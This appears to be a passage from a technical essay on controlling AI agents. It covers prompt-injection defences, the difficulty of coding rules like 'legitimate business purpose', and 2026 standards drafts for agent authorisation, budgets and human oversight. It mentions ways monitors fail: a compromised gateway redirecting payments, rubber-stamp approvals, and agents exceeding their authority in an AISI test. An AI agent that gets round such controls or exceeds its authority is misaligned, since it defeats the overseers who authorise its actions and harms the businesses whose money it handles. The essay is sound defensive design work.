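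Agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as without it. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, they completed one to five fewer, depending on the model. In the smaller Toolathlon test, they completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without any policy. The main drawback was speed. An average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 seconds without it.

All of this assumes the generated rule matches the user's intent. Keeping untrusted text away from the model stops attackers from rewriting the rule, but the model can still misread the request, and no person checks the result. A vague request also produces a broad rule. If the inbox contains messages from two people called Bob, "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either.

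Even a perfect rule checks only whether an action matches the user's request, not whether the user had the authority to make it. If the Acme invoice is for 6,000 euros, nothing in the rule would make Sapien stop the payment, although the mandate forbids it. A company would still need fixed rules that check every transfer. Tiffany and colleagues similarly suggest a separate confirmation step for high-stakes actions.

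### Vehicles in the park

Clause 8 requires each payment to serve a legitimate business purpose. "Legitimate" is an open-textured term. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gives the standard example of such a term, the word "vehicle" in a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes.

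Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with a case in which the word itself is clear. Some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but the rule was probably never meant to cover monuments. The legal scholar Schauer explains that Fuller was attacking the idea that the ordinary meaning of single words settles the clear cases.

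The phrase "legitimate business purpose" causes both kinds of difficulty. Paying for steel that a factory has ordered clearly qualifies, but paying a struggling supplier two months early may not. A payment to a casino looks improper until someone learns that the company rented the casino's conference hall.

### Four options for clause 8

| Option | Possible version | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
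| Numeric proxy | The amount is within 2% of a purchase order | Passes a television that an employee ordered for home; refuses an emergency plumber who has no order |
| List of cases | Materials and rent are legitimate; gifts and casinos are not | Passes a bribe labelled "materials"; refuses the conference hall |
| Model as judge | A model reads the invoice and the order, then answers yes or no | May believe a well-written false invoice |
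| Human decision | The finance officer approves each payment | May approve the hundredth request of the day unread |

The numeric proxy is the only option that Cedar's tools could fully analyse, but it replaces the original question with an easier one. Hong and colleagues give an example from customer service: "do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it". This rule can be enforced by keeping the tool locked until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but then a customer who writes "I want my money back" gets no compensation.

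Turning a rule into code requires choices even when the rule already contains a number. In an experiment by Conti, Hartzog and colleagues, 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce a speed limit. They worked separately with speed readings from an hour-long commute, according to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. Robohub reports that the experiment showed that even such simple rules raise unexpected questions. For example, a programmer must decide whether ten minutes of driving above the limit counts as one violation or hundreds.

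A list of cases is easier for staff to understand and correct, and an auditor can read it. But it will always omit new kinds of payment, and its categories need interpretation too. For example, someone has to decide whether a supplier's football tickets are a gift or marketing.

A model can take more of the circumstances into account, including a case that nobody foresaw, but different models may reach different verdicts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five model interpreters apply 56 rules adapted from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude, and warns that models can diverge even on clearly written rules. Agreement between models would not be enough either. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that a model asked whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" presents a value judgment as fact and hides the competing readings. The model's answer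 also takes the place of the reasons a judge would have to give, so a finance officer who sees only "legitimate: yes" has no reasoning to challenge.

A person can ask the supplier a question, give reasons and take responsibility. But people are slow and inconsistent, and the finance officer might be committing the fraud.

The first three options are probably best used to decide which payments a person examines. A payment could go through automatically if it belongs to a routine category and matches an order and a delivery note from two different employees. Everything else would wait for the finance officer. The model could send a routine-looking payment to the officer but could not release a waiting one, so an attacker who fooled it could get through only payments that the other checks already allow. Two employees working together could still get a false payment through, so someone outside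 the finance department should regularly audit a random sample of the automatic payments.

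## The proposals before standards bodies in 2026

In 2026 engineers and companies sent standards bodies many proposals for controlling AI agents. Most concern the identities, messages and records around a rule rather than the rule itself. If an agent is about to pay a supplier 2,000 euros, for example, each kind of proposal would help answer a different question about that payment.

| What it would standardise | Question about the transfer |
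|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent is paying, and for whom? |
| Carried authorization | What has the agent's owner allowed it to do? |
| Decision | May this transfer go ahead now? |
| Record | What shows afterwards that someone approved it? |
| Rule | What exactly does the daily limit forbid? |

Many of these proposals are Internet-Drafts at the IETF. The IETF does not endorse an individual draft, even if its author marks it as intended for the "Standards Track", and the draft expires after six months unless the author renews it. If a working group adopts a draft, the group takes over the text but can still rewrite or abandon it.

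### Identity, carried authorization and records

Work on identity has got furthest. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing standards, such as OAuth, to agents. It defines no new protocol and is partly meant to identify gaps for later work. Its six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. The IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with how programs prove their identity to each other, has adopted the draft and continues it under a new name. A verified identity would help with the approval rule (clause 3 of the payment mandate), because the monitor could reliably tell the agent from the employee it acts for. The company would still have to decide which of them is the "requester".

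*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) is a proposal for carried authorization in which an agent turns its user's request into a Rego policy. An authorization server shows the user a plain-language description. If the user agrees, the server issues a signed token that records what the screen showed and when the user clicked. This individual draft from Alibaba and Cisco, published in March, resembles the later Rego-in-OAuth draft.

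In the example, the user agrees to "Add items under $50 to cart" during a one-day promotion, but the shop enforces a sample policy that tests only whether the amount is at most $50. The policy therefore allows a purchase of exactly $50, and it doesn't restrict the agent to filling a cart or count its purchases. The token's expiry time does enforce the end of the promotion. The sample also lacks the keyword *if*, which Open Policy Agent has required since version 1.0, so a current engine with default settings would reject it. A standard that borrows Rego should probably name the version.

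Iman Schrock's individual draft, which had reached revision 12 by August, covers records of high-risk actions in the form of signed receipts. Saha (2026), in *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*, points out that such receipts can prove that a manager approved a transfer, but cannot show whether the transfer still fits a budget that other payments have been using up all morning.

### Decide, act, report

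AADP is an individual draft by one engineer in Amsterdam. The September version is its third and expires on 5 March 2027. AuthZEN standardises one question and one answer, whereas AADP adds a report after the action and requires the decision point to remember budgets and approvals between calls. A transfer goes through these steps:

1. The payment gateway, as the enforcement point, sends a "decide" request with the action, its parameters, its cost and a unique number.
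2. The decision point evaluates its rules, reserves the money in the budget and saves a record.
3. It returns a permit with a number and any obligations.
4. The gateway makes the transfer.
5. The gateway sends exactly one report, with the outcome "success", "failure", "timeout" or "not_attempted".

The reservation enforces the daily limit (clause 2) when three 2,000-euro transfers arrive together, the case in which a Dogwood rule based on completed payments fails.

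| Transfer | Reserved before | Verdict | Reserved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | Permit | 2,000 |
| Second | 2,000 | Permit | 4,000 |
| Third | 4,000 | Deny, "budget_exhausted" | 4,000 |

The decision point must check the budget and reserve the money in a single step, so that two transfers can't both use the same money. If the decision point runs as several copies, they must behave as one. Payment tools with different names can share a budget. AADP requires every conforming product to reserve the money, whereas a Dogwood author has to remember to count requests.

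The harder question is when to release a reservation. AADP gives different instructions depending on what the gateway reports about the first transfer.

| Report | What AADP requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Record the result |
| Failure | Record the result; the draft doesn't specify whether the 2,000 euros become available again |
| Timeout (outcome unknown) | Don't retry unless the gateway can establish that no money moved |
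| None before the permit's deadline | Cancel the permit and release the 2,000 euros |

The case in the last row can break the daily limit. Suppose the gateway sends the first payment to the bank and crashes before reporting it. When the deadline passes, the decision point releases 2,000 euros. A new request for the third transfer then succeeds, bringing the total the bank has paid out to 6,000 euros.

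Saha requires the release because a caller could otherwise use up the whole budget by requesting permits and never reporting. The risk is real, but for payments it would be safer to hold the money until someone has checked with the bank. AADP allows this, because although it recommends a deadline on every permit that reserves budget, a decision point may omit the deadline if its developers document another way to recover reservations.

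AADP handles approvals better than Dogwood does. For a 2,800-euro transfer, the decision point would return "propose" and open an approval request with its own deadline. After a manager approves, the decision point evaluates the transfer again, so an exhausted budget or an emergency stop still blocks the payment. Each approval works only once, so two simultaneous transfers can't share it. Before requesting approval, the decision point must also reject any payment that exceeds its fixed bounds. AADP records who approved the transfer but doesn't require the approver to be someone other than the requester, so the company's own rules must cover that part of clause 3.

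The draft is less consistent about irreversible actions. According to its abstract, no irreversible action will run autonomously, but the detailed rules require reversibility only for actions in the category "auto". Actions in another category, "auto_capped", can run within a budget even if they are irreversible. A 2,000-euro transfer under the mandate needs no approval and is hard to undo, so a company could put it in "auto_capped" and follow the detailed rules while contradicting the abstract.

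The most useful requirement for auditors is that every log entry must identify the policy behind the decision, and the company must keep that policy as long as the entry, even after replacing it. Otherwise, an operator could raise the daily limit, make a payment and restore the limit, and the log would show only a permitted transfer.

AADP does not define a policy language. Only the verdict and its reason pass between the two sides. A denial can list a budget's window as "24h", but the draft doesn't specify whether this means a calendar day or any 24-hour period, so two conforming products could give different verdicts.

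There is still little evidence that separate teams could build compatible products. The draft lists only one decision point, onedoor, and five enforcement points written for it. Onedoor rejects amounts in an action's parameters if they are written in the format AADP prescribes, including the 40-euro payment in the draft's own example. One of the enforcement points sends its report before the action has happened. Someone outside the project has, however, used the draft to test a record format.

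### Checking again where the effect occurs

AADP relies on the gateway to perform the action it asked about. A compromised gateway could request approval for a payment to one account and send the money to another. *Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws* (Das, 2026) proposes a second check at the point where the action takes effect. This is also an individual draft, written by a self-described independent inventor, dated 5 September and expiring on 9 March 2027. It is meant for defence, critical infrastructure, space systems and similar uses, because such checks would be disproportionate for most AI applications.

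In one example, an agent tries to open an industrial valve to 80%. The safety rules let the agent open it up to 35% on its own. Opening it further requires current sensor readings, safe pressure and an operator's approval.

1. Software turns the proposal into a record of the operation, its target and its purpose. The valve doesn't move.
2. A protected component outside the model checks the record against the rules. If it passes, the component issues a permission tied to the record's digest, a short code computed from its contents: digest = HASH(CANONICALIZE(record)). Canonicalizing means writing the record in one standard form, so that every system computes the same code.
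3. The valve's controller recomputes the digest. It checks that the permission is for this controller, unexpired, unused and issued under the current version of the rules. It also checks the required conditions again, such as the pressure.
4. The controller marks the permission as used and opens the valve in a single step.

If the agent changes the value from 80% to 90% after the operator approves, the digest no longer matches and the controller refuses the action. For the mandate, a rule change at noon would cancel a permission issued at 11:59 but not yet used. Das acknowledges that these protections fail if the agent has another way to control the valve. A local check also cannot combine a remote action and its record into a single step, so a bank would need to take part, for instance by recognising repeated requests.

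The draft's "Governance Constraint Set" is the part closest to a rule language. It lists 21 kinds of entry, including permitted recipients, data scope, time constraints, operational thresholds, required approvals and jurisdiction, but gives no syntax for writing them. For example, the list contains "operational threshold" but no way to define a 24-hour total. A system may have to satisfy several countries' rules at once, but the draft doesn't specify which entry takes precedence if those rules conflict. Das names eight elements that the IETF might standardise, such as the record format, the digest and error codes, but the constraint set is not among them.

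The draft starts after someone with authority has settled the legal questions of whether a system is high-risk, whether a practice is prohibited and whether human oversight is sufficient. This is sensible, since engineers at the IETF have no authority to interpret European law. But it leaves out the step of translating law into rules, where experienced coders and language models disagreed most.

### What a machine could check under Article 14

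Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to allow effective oversight by people, is a good test of how far such a design can go. An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that rejects job applicants is likely to be. In Das's employment example, the agent can recommend a rejection, but the personnel database doesn't record the rejection until a reviewer has approved that decision on that applicant.

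| Part of Article 14 | A monitor could check that | A person would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Override the system's output | No rejection takes effect without approval of that exact decision | Whether the reviewer felt free to disagree |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen showed the reasons before the approval | Whether the reviewer understood them |
| Intervene or halt safely | A stop command blocks every new action | Which state is safe |
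| Stay aware of over-reliance on the system | The reviewer took more than a few seconds | Whether the reviewer considered the application |
| Have two people confirm certain biometric identifications | Two different people confirmed the same result | Whether both were competent, and whether a legal exception applies |

The last row comes closest to a ready-made machine rule because it contains a number. The controller can refuse a second approval from the same person or one that refers to an earlier version of the result. In the other rows, the monitor can verify only that a step took place. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on every rejection would pass all the checks in the first three rows. Article 14 also requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context, so someone has to decide what is proportionate before the system runs.

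The published software for this design demonstrates a customer-service case with invented data. It does not implement the human-approval check, and it does not yet test any part of the design.

The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Harmonised standards are meant to make those duties more concrete. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline for these standards, and the Commission cited the delay when it proposed the postponement in November 2025. Without a harmonised standard for human oversight, a company would have to justify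 its own approval design.

### NIST starts with identity

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). In the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) described a possible NIST project. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

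So far NIST has mainly recommended existing standards. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on those responses, advises companies to give each agent its own identity and short-lived, narrow credentials. It mentions AuthZEN as a way to make more detailed authorization decisions. It also warns that too many approval requests lead people to approve without reading. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login prompts until someone accepts one. This is a serious problem for any design that treats an approval as proof of oversight. In October, NIST published a follow-up post on the design of agent identity systems.

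*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published the same month by NIST, NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices for preventing, detecting and reporting incidents in which agents exceed their authority. ("Super intelligence" is now the US administration's term for AI in general.) The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. The guidance counts it as an incident when an agent, without instruction, significantly compromises "explicit or implicit policies" set by its operator. This would cover cases like the AISI test, where nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, but a monitor cannot enforce an implicit policy until someone writes it down.

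In November, NIST also published draft terminology for attacks on agents and invited comments until 18 December. Shared names for attacks would help security teams compare incidents, but "transfer" could still mean different things in two payment tools.

### Whether to start on a rule language now

No standards body appears to have begun work on a rule language specifically for agents. AADP and AuthZEN leave the language to each product, and the adopted IETF draft describes how to apply existing standards. The proposals to carry Rego policies in OAuth remain individual drafts. OASIS is developing ACAL, but as a general access-control language. OWASP's Agent Control Standard aims to make rules portable between agent frameworks. In comments to NIST, the digital identity company SpruceID recommended formally verifiable policy languages such as Cedar.

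Standards bodies have good reasons to wait. Dogwood is four months old, and FORGE and Tether also date from this year. A committee that started now might choose Rego or Cedar because both are mature, but clauses 2 and 4 would then still depend on each vendor's own way of keeping totals and provenance labels. Gaps in a standard can last a long time, as XACML's lack of standard obligation types has. Identity standards arguably have to come first, since two systems can't apply the same approval rule if they disagree about who approved.

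However, companies are writing rules for agents now, and each new rule in a private format is one more to translate later. Companies such as Microsoft, with its control layer, and Amazon, with its gateway, are already making some of the choices that a committee would make. If a standards body waits for the research to settle, one vendor's language may become the standard in practice. A group that began in 2027 would also be unlikely to finish before Europe's first high-risk duties apply that December, given how slowly ALFA has moved at OASIS.

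There is a stronger case for delaying a standard syntax than for delaying a standard meaning. A standards body could leave the choice of language open and start by defining terms such as "transfer" and "24 hours" and specifying what happens when a fact is missing. It could also publish test cases with expected verdicts. One test might submit three 2,000-euro transfers at once against a 5,000-euro limit. Another might crash the gateway after the bank has paid a 2,000-euro transfer but before the gateway reports the payment. A decision point that then returned the 2,000 euros to the available limit would fail, whatever language its rules were written in.
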